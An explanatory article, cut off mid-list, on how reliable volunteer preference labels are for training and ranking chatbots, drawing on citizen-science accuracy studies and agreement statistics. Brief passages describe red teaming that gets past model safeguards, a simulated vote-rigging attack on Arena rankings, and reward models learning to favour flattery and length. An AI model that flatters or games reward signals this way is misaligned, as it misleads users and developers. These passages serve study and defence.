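# How reliable is preference data from large volunteer annotation communities?

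## What is volunteer preference data, and what does it mean to call it reliable?

Preference data consists of human judgements about which answers from an AI system are better. Someone reads two or more answers to the same question and picks the best one, and each pick is a preference label. AI developers use these labels to train chatbots and to rank them against each other. Lambert (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the main training method, that professional workforces produce the data for the most popular chatbots. He gives an example of a smaller contract with a data vendor that costs about $500,000. Other labels come from volunteers, who are unpaid and either join a project to help it or vote while using a free service.

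### What developers do with the labels

A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, first learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. This makes it fluent, but a likely continuation of a question is often a poor answer to it. Developers want to train the model further to give good answers. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but picking the better of two is much easier. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) applied this idea to AI agents. A person compared short clips of an agent's behaviour, and the researchers used those choices to build a reward that they trained the agent to maximize.

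OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, used the same idea to train a language model called InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company hired 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers for the model to imitate. The contractors then ranked different outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts. The team used these rankings to train a reward model, a second model that takes a question and an answer and returns a single score. Training pushes the score of the preferred answer above that of the rejected one. Finally, the team trained the language model to write answers that the reward model scored highly. The contractors preferred the outputs of a small InstructGPT to those of GPT-3, a model more than 100 times its size.

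The reward model scores many answers that no person reads, and the labellers' habits carry over to those scores. If labellers tend to pick the longer answer, the reward model will score long answers higher, and the chatbot will become wordy. Lambert lists this among the known problems, along with a preference for flattery and for answers that merely start well. He also points out that the preferred answer need not be correct. Both answers to a history question may be wrong, and a label that picks the less wrong one is still useful for training.

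Ranking models uses the same kind of label. When the two answers come from different models, each label records which model's answer the annotator preferred, and a statistical formula (usually the Bradley–Terry model) turns thousands of these labels into a ranking.

Red teaming means deliberately trying to make an AI system fail so that developers can record and fix the failures. A red teamer submits a prompt and the bad answer it produced, such as instructions for making a poison. Preference labels rarely reveal such failures, because a person comparing two polite answers to an ordinary question is unlikely to use the unusual wording that gets past a model's safeguards. A serious failure is also useful to record even if only one person in ten thousand can find it, whereas a single preference label is of little use by itself.

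### Where the volunteers come from

Some volunteers join a project because they want it to succeed. OpenAssistant is the main example in this field. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports that over 13,500 volunteers helped to write, rate and rank chatbot replies for a free public dataset.

Other people come for free access to good chatbots, and their votes are a by-product. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a visitor types in any question, gets answers from two unnamed models and votes for one of them (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, *Chatbot Arena*, 2024). The voters are unpaid, but the site had reached $100 million in annualized revenue by June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). The article also reports that Arena's chief executive sees it as competing for the same money as the firms that sell paid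 human labelling.

Contests are another source, mostly for red teaming. Entrants try to break a model within a set time, for points, a place on a scoreboard and sometimes a prize. Most earn nothing, so it makes sense to count them as volunteers, though a large enough prize makes this less clear.

These motives affect what people look at and how carefully. OpenAssistant volunteers work through tasks the project needs done. Arena visitors ask their own questions, so they know what they wanted from the answer, but they lose nothing by voting carelessly. Contestants look for whatever scores points, and a badly designed scoring rule will lead hundreds of them to look for the same trivial failure.

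Paid crowdworkers are non-specialists who do short tasks through an online marketplace. The employer can set detailed instructions and throw out bad work. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) paid people $14 an hour to compare chatbot answers and then discarded 151 of 972 judgements, for reasons such as failed attention checks. Screened experts take more effort to find. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) started SciArena, a site that ranks AI models on questions about the scientific literature, with 102 researchers who each had at least two peer-reviewed publications and an hour of training. Only then did they count votes from the wider research community. OpenAI's contractors had no such specialist credentials. According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers collect this data, OpenAI screened them partly on how well they agreed with its own researchers, so high agreement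 afterwards is partly a result of how they were hired.

How volunteers compare with professionals on preference tasks is something Lambert still lists as an open question.

### Five questions about reliability

"Reliable" can mean several things here, and the same set of labels can do well on one and badly on another.

The most familiar meaning of "reliable" is accurate. Researchers measure accuracy by comparing labels with a gold label, an answer they treat as correct. If one chatbot gives 102 for 17 × 6 and another gives 112, a vote for the second is a mistake. Most preference tasks have no answer this certain, and the nearest substitute is expert opinion. Three SciArena authors reviewed 133 votes from its open community and judged 73.7% clearly reasonable, 17.3% defensible and 9.0% wrong. They were checking their own platform, so it would be unwise to rely on the exact figures.

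One test of reliability is whether the same person would give the same label again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten of the paid participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days, without seeing their earlier choices, and picked the same side 68.0% of the time. The figure fell to 58.6% for comparisons where they had originally called one answer only slightly better. SciArena's trained researchers repeated 94% of their votes after at least two weeks. The first sample was tiny and the tasks were very different, so the gap doesn't prove that experts are more consistent, but it does show that repeatability can't be taken for granted. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that some labels reflect no preference at all, because people asked for an opinion will give one whether or not they hold it. They also caution against relying on repeatability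 alone, because a person who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will repeat their labels even if the developer had emotional support in mind.

SciArena measured both agreement between experts and each expert's consistency over time. When a second expert from a closely related field judged the same answers, the two matched 82% of the time. Experts matched their own earlier votes 94% of the time, so much of the disagreement between them probably comes from lasting differences of opinion, and the rest from momentary slips.

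Another question is whether the annotators represent the people the model will serve. Of the InstructGPT contractors, 53% were in Southeast Asia, 17% were in the United States, and 75% were under 35, according to *Decoding Alignment*. Even if they were careful, consistent and unanimous, their preferences could differ from those of a 60-year-old in Brazil. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their model as aligned to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers. Volunteer pools have their own skew because volunteers select themselves. In OpenAssistant's survey of 270 contributors, respondents were overwhelmingly men.

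The final check is whether somebody can rig the result. Anyone can vote on an open site, and a high rank is worth money to the company that gets it. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) simulated an attack on a set of 55,000 Arena votes. When the attacker controlled 10% of the votes, each of the three models they tested rose by at least four places. Controlling that many votes would be hard, but the other four checks could all miss such an attack, because a paid cheat can vote consistently.

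### Measuring agreement beyond chance

A raw agreement figure is hard to read, because two people who flip coins will agree on half of all two-way choices. Researchers therefore use chance-corrected agreement, most often a statistic called kappa. The version for two people is Cohen's kappa, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines as

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the share of items on which the two people agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if their choices had nothing to do with each other.

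Say Ana and Ben each compare the same 100 pairs of answers. Each picks the left-hand answer 50 times, and they make the same pick on 75 pairs, so their observed agreement, p_o, is 0.75. If their choices were unrelated, both would pick left on 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of pairs and both would pick right on another 25%, so their chance agreement, p_e, is 0.50. Kappa is then (0.75 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.5. A kappa of 0 means agreement at the level of chance and 1 means perfect agreement, so Ana and Ben are halfway between the two.

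Real preference labels often fall in this range. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), pairs of annotators picked the same answer 72.1% of the time, and Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for larger groups, was 0.421. A common rule of thumb is that kappa should be at least 0.6.

That rule needs some caution, because kappa can be low despite high agreement when one answer is much more common than the other. Two annotators in *PairPref* (2026) agreed on 97.75% of the judgements in one check, but their kappa was −0.010, slightly worse than chance. They gave almost everything the same label, so chance alone predicted 97.77% agreement. Another statistic can give a very different score for the same labels. On a yes-or-no question where only 11.8% of answers were "yes", *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* reports a kappa of 0.411 but a score of 0.846 on an alternative called Gwet's AC1. The scores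 differ because, as *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) explains, nobody observes the chance level directly, and different statistics calculate it from different assumptions about how people would label if they had nothing to agree about. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to choosing between these statistics, describes comparisons between similar tasks as more informative than any fixed scale.

The problem is fairly mild for ordinary preference votes, because the two sides of the screen win about equally often. SciArena's voters, for example, chose answer A 9,107 times and answer B 9,392 times. The problem is much worse for safety labels, because nearly every answer is harmless and the purpose of labeling is to find the few that aren't.

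### Which errors go away with more labels

Having many volunteers makes up for random error, which differs from label to label. This is the usual argument for using them, but it doesn't apply to systematic bias, which is error that many annotators share.

Suppose a task has a right answer and 80% of the pairs are ordinary. On these, each person independently picks the better answer 70% of the time. The other 20% are misleading because the worse answer is longer and looks more thorough. On these, each person picks the better answer only 40% of the time. The majority pick for each pair becomes its final label. The table gives the percentage of final labels that are correct.

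| People per pair | Ordinary pairs | Misleading pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% | 64% |
| 3 | 78% | 35% | 70% |
| 11 | 92% | 25% | 79% |
| 25 | 98% | 15% | 82% |

With 25 people judging each pair, the majority makes almost no errors on ordinary pairs. On misleading pairs, adding people makes the majority more likely to choose the wrong answer. With a million volunteers, the majority would be wrong on every misleading pair, and overall accuracy would be 80%, slightly below the figure for 25.

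In practice, combining several people's labels helps modestly. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), a single labeler agreed with the researchers' choice of summary 72% of the time, and the majority of three labelers agreed 77% of the time. The majority would have agreed 81% of the time if the labelers' errors had been independent and the researchers always right. Shared bias among the labelers could explain the shortfall, as could errors by the researchers, who agreed with each other only about 65% to 80% of the time when they had not discussed the summaries first.

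Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, offer a way to separate these causes by treating the error in a label as the sum of three parts: the difficulty of the item, the stable leanings of the annotator, and passing circumstances such as tiredness. Errors from tiredness average out over many labels. Errors from one person's leanings also average out if other people lean in other directions, so it matters who is in the pool. If an item is difficult in a way that misleads everyone in the same direction, the error remains however many people vote.

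### Why the evidence starts with citizen science

Citizen science is research in which members of the public collect or classify data, usually without pay. Astronomers have asked volunteers to sort galaxies by shape, and ecologists have asked them to identify the animals in photographs from automatic cameras. These projects have run for years with large crowds, and researchers have compared the volunteers' answers with those of experts and recorded who did the work and when people stopped. Citizen science is the natural place to look first because no comparable body of evidence exists for volunteers who judge chatbots.

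Most citizen science tasks have a right answer. The animal in a photograph is either a zebra or not, even if the picture is too blurry for anyone to tell. Preference tasks mostly lack a right answer, and developers have known this from the start. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early experiment with language models, warned that its comparisons had no unambiguous ground truth, especially when the two outputs were similar. A volunteer's accuracy in identifying zebras is therefore weak evidence of how well they can judge which of two condolence letters is kinder. It may be better evidence of how they would do on arithmetic or computer code, where one of the two answers can simply be wrong. Findings about behaviour, such as how long people stay or what they will do for points, are more likely to apply to preference tasks, because they depend less on whether a right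 answer exists.

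## How accurate are volunteers when the right answer is known?

Volunteers typically identify plants and animals correctly 70% to 95% of the time, according to *Assessing data quality in citizen science* (Kosmala, Wiggins and colleagues, 2016). *Freshwater monitoring across the globe* (2025) gives a similar range, 70% to 90%, for volunteers' water-quality data measured against laboratory values. Much of the spread comes from differences in task difficulty. In one plant survey that Kosmala and colleagues cite, volunteers were right 82% of the time on easy species and 65% on hard ones, while professionals were right 88% of the time. In another project, volunteers correctly identified the genus of a street tree (such as maple or oak) 94% of the time, but the exact species only 79% of the time.

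### How often volunteers are accurate enough

Kosmala and colleagues conclude that volunteers can match professionals, but they argue from selected examples. In *The Accuracy of Citizen Science Data* (2017), Aceves-Bueno, Adeleye and colleagues tried to include every relevant study. They started from 16 known studies and followed citations until they found no new ones. This gave them 63 studies in ecology and environmental science, all published before 2014, that compared volunteers' data with reference data, usually from professionals. The studies contained 1,363 comparisons, on measurements ranging from species counts to nitrogen in water samples.

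The original researchers had used different statistics, so Aceves-Bueno and colleagues set a minimum standard for each of the main kinds.

| Type of comparison | Minimum standard | Number of comparisons | Share that met it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | At least 80% | 525 | 55% |
| Significance test | No significant difference | 528 | 62% |
| Correlation | At least 0.5 | 81 | 51% |

The studies' abstracts were much more positive, with 73% describing the volunteers' data favorably and 13% unfavorably. One reason is that a paper with many comparisons can, without being dishonest, praise the ones in which volunteers did well. Another is that researchers have no shared definition of "reliable", so 70% agreement satisfies some of them and not others.

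How many comparisons pass therefore depends heavily on the threshold. If 50% agreement were enough, 86% of the comparisons would pass instead of 55%. Aceves-Bueno and colleagues call their own standards relatively low, and the significance test is especially easy to pass. Volunteers pass if the gap between them and professionals is no bigger than chance would explain, and a small study will often miss a real gap. About a fifth of the studies had fewer than ten volunteers. When the team pooled the results of all the tests, volunteers and professionals differed significantly.

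Their main advice is to choose the standard before collecting any data, based on what the data is for. A survey that only needs to detect a catastrophic loss of mussels can tolerate errors that would ruin a study of small changes.

### Why the published figures can mislead

Most published studies are favourable to volunteers. *The academic impact of Open Science* (2025), a review, lists 46 studies in which volunteer data was as good as professional data or better, 24 with mixed or neutral results and 8 in which it was worse. But projects with bad data may never publish. The review cites a survey in which only 12% of citizen science projects had contributed data to a peer-reviewed article. The projects that are tested are probably better than average too. Aceves-Bueno and colleagues note that volunteers were trained in about three quarters of the studies they reviewed, and that researchers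 had designed most of the studies specifically to test data quality. On the other hand, volunteers in most of these studies took part for less than a month, so the figures largely leave out the long-running projects where people have time to improve.

Errors by the professionals also distort the figures. Suppose a volunteer and a professional each answer 95% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will both be right on 90.25% of questions and both wrong on 0.25%, so they will agree on 90.5%. A researcher who treats the professional's answers as correct will report that the volunteer is 90.5% accurate, and may wrongly conclude that the professional is better. If the two tend to make the same mistakes, the researcher will instead overestimate the volunteer's accuracy.

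Professionals make plenty of mistakes. Experienced observers flying over Alaska in ideal conditions recorded only 68% of the moose known to be there, according to Kosmala and colleagues. Experts assessing city trees agreed with each other on the species 98% of the time, but on the tree's condition only 89% of the time. The fairest test is to score volunteers and professionals against the same independent standard. A systematic search of the literature up to 2015 found only seven such comparisons, and the professionals were more accurate in four of them. Seven comparisons are too few to settle which group is more accurate, but they give little support to the assumption that a professional's answer is always better.

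In *The potential for citizen science to produce reliable and useful information*, Brown and Williams (2018) are more sceptical about citizen science, especially about websites that accept any sighting from anyone, but they blame weak project design more than the use of volunteers. In the studies they looked at, volunteers often did about as well as professionals at straightforward identification but worse on difficult species.

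### Snapshot Serengeti

Snapshot Serengeti gave a large crowd a fairly easy task. Motion-triggered cameras in Tanzania's Serengeti National Park took over a million bursts of photographs, and more than 28,000 volunteers identified the animals on a public website. The volunteers had no formal training and picked from a list of 48 species and groups. Swanson, Kosmala and colleagues (2016) describe the results in *A generalized approach for producing, quantifying, and validating citizen science data*.

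About 27 volunteers looked at each image that contained an animal, and the species with the most votes became the crowd's answer, even without a majority. Experts reviewed 3,829 randomly chosen images and could identify the animals in 3,800 of them. The crowd's answer matched theirs on 3,750, or 97.9% of all the images reviewed. The 29 images that experts couldn't identify made up more than a third of the crowd's errors, because the website gave volunteers no way to mark an image as impossible to identify.

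Individual experts scored 96.6% on the same test, slightly below the crowd. This is weak evidence that the crowd is better, because of how the team built the gold labels. Most images had only one expert. Two of the authors made the final decision whenever that expert disagreed with the crowd or found the image particularly hard. If the expert and the crowd made the same mistake, nobody checked the label again.

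Single volunteers were right about 85% of the time. With five people per image, accuracy rose to about 90%, with ten to 95%, and with twenty it approached 98%. Most images needed far fewer people than they got, and the votes themselves showed which ones needed more. Swanson and colleagues measured disagreement with a statistic called evenness:

evenness = −(Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ) / ln S

where S is the number of different species that volunteers named and pᵢ is the share of votes for species i. Evenness is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if the votes split equally. If 24 people say wildebeest and one says buffalo, it is 0.24. If seven say wildebeest, five say buffalo and three say topi (another antelope), wildebeest still wins, but evenness is 0.95. When evenness was below 0.25, the winning answer was correct 99.9% of the time. Above 0.75, it was correct 71% of the time. A project can use this to send only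 the doubtful images to an expert.

Accuracy varied widely between species. The crowd was right every time about giraffes and hippos, but only 70% of the time about jackals and 50% about aardwolves, which look like small striped hyenas. Accuracy stayed low even with 30 people for civets, genets and striped hyenas, which were all very rare in the images. People get little practice with rare animals and, as Swanson and colleagues point out, are especially keen to report them.

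Labels for rare species are also less reliable, because false labels on the many other images can outnumber the true ones. If 50 of 100,000 images show a civet and the crowd mislabels one in a thousand of the others as a civet, it will produce about 100 false civet labels. Even if it also finds all 50 real civets, two thirds of its civet labels will be wrong, although its overall accuracy is 99.9%.

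Results from one project also don't carry over exactly to others. *Camera settings and biome influence the accuracy of citizen science approaches* compares three camera projects that combined votes in the same way. Accuracy was 97.9% for Snapshot Serengeti, 93.5% for AmazonCam Tambopata, and lower still for Wildwatch Kenya.

### When the thing to find is rare or hard to see

A project that counts marine iguanas in the Galápagos also had a problem with rarity, but in a different form. In *Citizen scientists reliably count endangered Galápagos marine iguanas from drone images*, Varela-Jaramillo, Winkelmann and colleagues (2025) asked 20 or 30 volunteers to mark the iguanas in each photograph. They defined accuracy as more than 95% agreement with experts on whether an image contained an iguana, and more than 80% on how many it contained.

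Volunteers agreed with experts on whether an image contained iguanas 97% to 98% of the time in each of the project's three phases. But about 90% of the test images contained no iguanas, so answering "no iguanas" every time would have scored about 90%. In images where experts saw iguanas, the volunteers detected them 68% of the time in the first phase, 94% in the second and 70% in the third. The best method of combining the volunteers' marks found 81% of the iguanas that experts counted across all three phases, but only 58% in the first phase, which had many poor images. The word "reliably" in the paper's title fits the second phase but overstates the volunteers' accuracy in the first.

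The team got better results than with the usual majority vote by accepting an iguana if at least five volunteers reported one, even if most of the others had missed it. A low threshold like this makes sense when an object is easy to overlook and people rarely report one that isn't there.

Divers have a harder task, since they can't go back and look at a photograph. *Assessing the limits* (Dimitriadis, Konsta and colleagues, 2026) reports a field comparison based on Mediterranean dives between 2012 and 2016. In the first part, 27 volunteers and accompanying experts recorded species and environmental threats on the same marked patches of seabed, each two metres square. Averaged over all listed items, the volunteers were right about 80% of the time. They did well on most threats, but scored 48% on tissue death, a sign of mass mortality, which is no better than guessing whether it was there.

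The second part of the study gives more reason to doubt that adding people fixes errors. The researchers asked 91 divers in Greece whether certain fish were present at their site, including the gilthead sea bream, which was absent but resembles several fish that live there. Among divers who had been to the site ten times or fewer, only 5% correctly reported it absent. Guessing would have given about 50%, so these divers were systematically biased, and a majority vote would almost certainly have confirmed a fish that wasn't there. Of the only 13 divers with more than 20 dives at the site, 92% got it right. The divers chose how often to visit, so this doesn't prove that practice improved their accuracy, but it suggests that a few people who know a place can be more reliable than many who don't.

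### Volunteers labelling text

The closest comparison to judging chatbot answers comes from *Lessons Learned from a Citizen Science Project for Natural Language Processing* (Klie, Lee and colleagues, 2023), in which volunteers relabelled part of a dataset that paid crowdworkers had already labelled. Each item paired a claim, such as "cities should ban cars", with a perspective, such as "fewer cars would mean cleaner air". Volunteers had to say whether the perspective supported, mildly supported, mildly opposed or opposed the claim, or was not a valid perspective. Over two months, 98 volunteers gave 1,481 labels to 906 pairs.

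The team recruited people through several channels and scored each group separately. The coarse score does not distinguish mild from full support, or mild from full opposition.

| Where volunteers heard of the project | People | Coarse accuracy | Fine accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| University courses | 14 | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| Mailing lists | 55 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Twitter | 8 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Not disclosed | 14 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
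| LinkedIn | 4 | 0.69 | 0.62 |

Three more people came from Facebook, but they supplied only five labels between them, three of which were skips, so Klie and colleagues left them out of the scores.

Only four volunteers came from LinkedIn, which is too few to conclude that LinkedIn users are bad annotators. The result for mailing lists is more reliable. These lists mostly reached people who work on language technology, so the volunteers were probably both interested in the task and good at it. A public appeal to strangers may not do as well.

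The gold labels also need some caution because they came from the original paid crowdworkers, after a further step to settle disagreements. A score of 0.92 therefore means that the students mostly agreed with those workers. If the workers had misread a claim, a volunteer who read it correctly would score lower. The volunteers' labels didn't go through a similar step to settle disagreements, so the scores don't show whether an individual volunteer is better or worse than an individual paid worker.

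Between the two columns of scores, every group lost 7 to 12 percentage points when it had to separate mild support from full support. A preference task that asks whether an answer is "slightly better" or "much better" requires a similar judgement of degree, and people are likely to be less reliable about how much better an answer is than about which answer is better.

### Training, checking and skipping

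Training seems to help, though by how much is unclear. In the analysis by Aceves-Bueno and colleagues, agreement was about 22 percentage points higher in projects that trained their volunteers, after adjusting for factors such as location and group size. The same model adds 68 points for volunteers with a health or financial stake in the result, which can't be taken literally because it predicts about 129% agreement for such volunteers at a marine site, even without training. The 525 agreement figures came from only 27 studies, so a few unusual studies could have had a large effect.

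Individual projects give more believable evidence. Volunteers who monitor monarch butterfly larvae attend workshops of 4 to 11 hours, and Kosmala and colleagues report that their data appears to be at least as good as hired field assistants'. Other projects train volunteers as they work. BeeWatch tells volunteers whether they identified a bee correctly, which improves their accuracy and makes them more likely to stay. Stardust@home, which asks people to search for grains of interstellar dust, mixes in images with known answers and shows volunteers how well they are doing. A site that collects preference labels could do the same by occasionally including a pair in which one answer contains a definite error.

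For *The Verification of Ecological Citizen Science Data* (2021), Baker, Drury and colleagues searched for information on how 259 ecological projects check their records and found none for 117 of them. Of the rest, 118 relied on experts, 24 on agreement within the community and 14 on automatic checks, with some using more than one method. Expert checking doesn't scale well, so Baker and colleagues propose letting software or the community handle most records and sending only flagged ones to experts. Project FeederWatch, which collects counts of birds at garden feeders, already flags unlikely reports automatically, and over three years only 1.3% of its records needed an expert. This approach misses plausible mistakes, such as a rare bird recorded as a common one.

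Researchers disagree about whether volunteers should be able to skip a question. Swanson and colleagues left out an "I don't know" button because students had overused it in an early test. Some volunteers clicked "nothing here" on blurry animals instead, and the share of these clicks was the best sign that an image was impossible to identify. Klie and colleagues added a skip button because being forced to answer frustrated people in their pilot. Most groups skipped about 10% of items, so there was little sign of abuse. However, the accuracy scores excluded skipped items, which made them higher. If a group skips 10% of items and gets 92% of the others right, it has labelled about 83% of all its items correctly.

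Both choices were probably right for their projects. Snapshot Serengeti had about 27 people per image, so even a guess added some information, and disagreement exposed the hard cases. Klie and colleagues averaged 1.63 labels per item, too few to reveal a guess. Chatbot Arena is closer to Klie and colleagues' project, because visitors ask their own questions and each pair of answers usually gets a single vote. If a visitor can't tell which answer is better and picks one anyway, there are usually no other votes to reveal the guess.

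## How much do volunteers differ in skill, and how can labels be weighted for it?

Some volunteers are much better than others, and a simple majority vote ignores this. In the Greek fish survey, for example, the few divers who knew the site well were far more accurate than the rest. Projects can give more weight to better annotators, but identifying them is hard because the right answers are often unknown.

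### How large the differences are

Space Warps asked volunteers to find gravitational lenses, which are galaxies massive enough to bend light from objects behind them into arcs or multiple images. The team expected only about one lens in every 5,000 images. About 37,000 volunteers made 11 million classifications in eight months (Marshall, Verma and colleagues, *Space Warps*, 2015). The team measured each volunteer's skill by mixing in images with known answers. Some contained a simulated lens, and others were real images that experts had checked and found to contain no lens.

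The project measured skill in bits, from 0 for someone who guesses to 1 for someone who is never wrong. A person who is right 90% of the time on both kinds of image scores 0.53, and one who is right 80% of the time scores 0.28. The average volunteer scored 0.04, which corresponds to being right about 62% of the time. Marshall and colleagues estimate that the whole crowd was equivalent to about 1,470 perfect classifiers. The most skilled 20% of volunteers had about 80% of the total skill.

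These figures probably understate the volunteers' skill. The software treated every newcomer as a guesser until they had classified enough known images to show otherwise, so an expert who looked at only three images would have scored close to 0.

Skill is easier to measure in datasets where every item has a known answer. Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026) compare six such datasets, labelled mostly by paid crowdworkers, in *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*. When 2,571 people sorted small photographs into ten everyday categories, their average accuracy was 95%, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 6 percentage points. When 44 people identified the genre of music clips, the average was 73% and the standard deviation was 24 points. Some of the music annotators labelled only a few clips, so luck accounts for part of that spread, but skill clearly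 varies much more on some tasks than on others.

### Whether practice helps

Space Warps volunteers who classified more images had higher skill scores, and very few who classified many had low scores. Volunteers may have learned from the feedback they got after each image with a known answer, or the weaker ones may have left sooner. But the software calculated scores in a way that would have made them rise even if neither had happened.

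To avoid rating people on one or two lucky answers, the software in effect added one right and one wrong answer to each person's record. Suppose a volunteer is right 80% of the time, which is a skill of 0.28 bits, and never improves. Before they see any known images, their estimated accuracy is 50% and their estimated skill is 0 bits. After ten known images of each kind, the estimates are typically 9/12, or 75%, and 0.19 bits. After 50 of each kind, the skill estimate is typically 0.26 bits.

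The average skill of the active crowd is slightly better evidence. It rose by about 10% over the first 40 days and fell by the same amount over the last 40. Marshall and colleagues suggest the rise may reflect learning, but it could also reflect a change in who was taking part.

Such data can easily mislead, as it did in a later project, Clump Scout, whose volunteers marked clumps (bright regions where stars are forming) in images of galaxies. *Galaxy Zoo* (Dickinson, Adams and colleagues, 2022) describes software that estimated how often each person missed a clump, how often they marked something that wasn't one, and how imprecise their marks were. On average, all three estimates rose as people did more images. This is more likely because the software started with optimistic assumptions about everyone and corrected them as data came in than because practice made people worse.

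A project could measure learning by testing volunteers early and late on equally hard images with known answers, and comparing only those who took both tests. Neither of these analyses did that. The best reason to expect some learning is still that feedback improved accuracy in projects like BeeWatch.

Accuracy also depends on how a project recruits people. Lyons and Zhang (2019) tested this in *Trade-offs in motivating volunteer effort*, an experiment on Zooniverse, which hosted both astronomy projects. They emailed 3,300 randomly chosen users, and 197 took part. The volunteers answered six questions about each photograph of Kenyan rangeland, such as whether it contained trees. With an ordinary invitation, 35% of classifications were right on all six questions. Accuracy on individual questions was higher, since someone who is right 84% of the time on each question will get all six right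 only 35% of the time.

Another group got an invitation and project page that also explained what their work would contribute to, and 49% of their classifications were fully right. A third group, told that they would be replacing paid student assistants, got 45% fully right, though the difference between them and the group with the ordinary invitation could be due to chance. They also classified fewer than half as many images per person. Lyons and Zhang can't tell whether the wording attracted more careful people or made the same people more careful.

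### What a majority vote can do

Suppose an odd number of people, n, answer a two-way question, and each is right with probability p. If their errors are independent, the probability that the majority is right is

P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k from (n + 1)/2 to n

where k is the number of people who are right and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of n. Five people who are each right 70% of the time are right together 84% of the time, and nine are right 90% of the time. Five people at 60% reach only 68%. It takes 25 of them to match the five at 70%, so a modest difference in skill can be worth a lot of extra volunteers.

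Real crowds usually do worse than this formula predicts. Given how accurate single volunteers were in Snapshot Serengeti, five of them should have been right 97% of the time, but they were right about 90% of the time. If anything, the formula should have underestimated their accuracy, because wrong votes could split between dozens of species. The volunteers' errors weren't independent. If they had been, Ben would be no more likely than usual to get an image wrong when Ana did. But if Ana can't identify a blurry jackal, Ben probably can't either.

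A majority vote also wastes information when skills differ. Say one annotator is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time. The majority of the three is right 79% of the time, so it would be better to follow the best annotator alone.

If each annotator's accuracy p is known and their errors are independent, the best weight for each vote is ln(p / (1 − p)). This gives 2.20 for the 90% annotator and 0.41 for each of the others, so the best annotator wins even when both others disagree. With accuracies of 80%, 70% and 70%, however, the weights are 1.39, 0.85 and 0.85, so no single person can outweigh the other two and the weighted vote always matches the majority. *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift* (2025) gives more general conditions under which a plain majority is already as good as the best possible method.

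### Weighting votes with known answers

Space Warps used its known images to estimate two probabilities for each volunteer: how often they said "lens" when there was one, and how often they said "lens" when there wasn't. Each new vote then updated the odds that an image contained a lens:

new odds = old odds × P(this vote if there is a lens) / P(this vote if there is no lens)

If a volunteer says yes to 90% of real lenses and 10% of empty images, a yes from them multiplies the odds that an image contains a lens by 0.9/0.1 = 9. For an image that starts with a 1% chance of containing a lens, the odds are 1 to 99. One such vote raises the chance to about 8%, a second to 45% and a third to 88%.

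If a volunteer says yes to 60% of images with lenses and 40% of images without them, their yes multiplies the odds that an image contains a lens by only 1.5. Answers from a volunteer who says yes equally often to both kinds of image don't change the odds. A volunteer who is always wrong is as useful as one who is always right, because the software reverses their answers.

The project's actual starting probability for each image was one in 5,000, and it counted an image as a candidate once the probability passed 95%. That would take six yes votes in a row from volunteers who are right 90% of the time, or 29 from volunteers who are right 60% of the time. The project removed an image from the site when its probability fell below one in ten million, which would take four no votes from volunteers who are right 90% of the time. In practice, images typically needed about ten votes to reach one of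 these limits.

This weighting worked much better than treating everyone alike. It detected about 90% of the simulated lenses, with very few false alarms. When Marshall and colleagues reran the analysis with everyone's accuracy fixed at 75%, the detection rate never reached 80%. In a harder second stage, in which volunteers re-examined the best candidates, the fixed-accuracy version didn't reach 60%. The team had chosen simulated lenses that were fairly easy to see, so the detection rate for real ones is probably lower.

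About 60% of the simulated lenses that were still missed seem to have been missed through bad luck, because their images went mostly to low-skill volunteers whose votes moved the probability of a lens up and down at random. A companion paper, *Space Warps II* (2015), found that counting only the classifications with the most power to change the result would have recovered 40% of the missed lenses. Showing a doubtful image to a few high-skill volunteers may therefore work better than showing it to many low-skill ones.

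Weighting can also save work. Galaxy Zoo normally had 40 volunteers inspect each galaxy. Dickinson and colleagues cite a study that applied the Space Warps method to the project and cut the effort needed by a factor of about 6.5.

The method has drawbacks, however. Known images made up 40% of what a new Space Warps volunteer saw, and the share never fell below 10%. The formula also assumes that votes are independent, but volunteers could read other people's opinions in a discussion forum before voting. If one post persuades five people, the formula counts their votes as five independent pieces of evidence.

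### Estimating skill without known answers

In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) worked with patient records, in which the recorded answers contain errors and the true answer may not be available. They could have counted each observer's errors if they had known the true answers, or worked out the most likely answers if they had known the error rates. They knew neither, so they estimated both together.

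The method describes each annotator with a confusion matrix, a table of how often the person gives each answer for each possible truth. Here is one for an overcautious annotator who checks whether chatbot answers are harmful:

| Annotator's label | When the answer is harmful | When the answer is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| "Harmful" | 95% | 30% |
| "Harmless" | 5% | 70% |

This person's "harmless" labels are more informative than their "harmful" ones, which a single accuracy figure wouldn't show. A "harmful" label from them raises the odds that the answer is harmful by a factor of about 3, while a "harmless" label lowers those odds by a factor of 14.

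The estimation uses a procedure called expectation-maximisation:

1. Make a first guess at the true answers, usually by majority vote.
2. Treat that guess as correct, and calculate each annotator's confusion matrix and how common each answer is.
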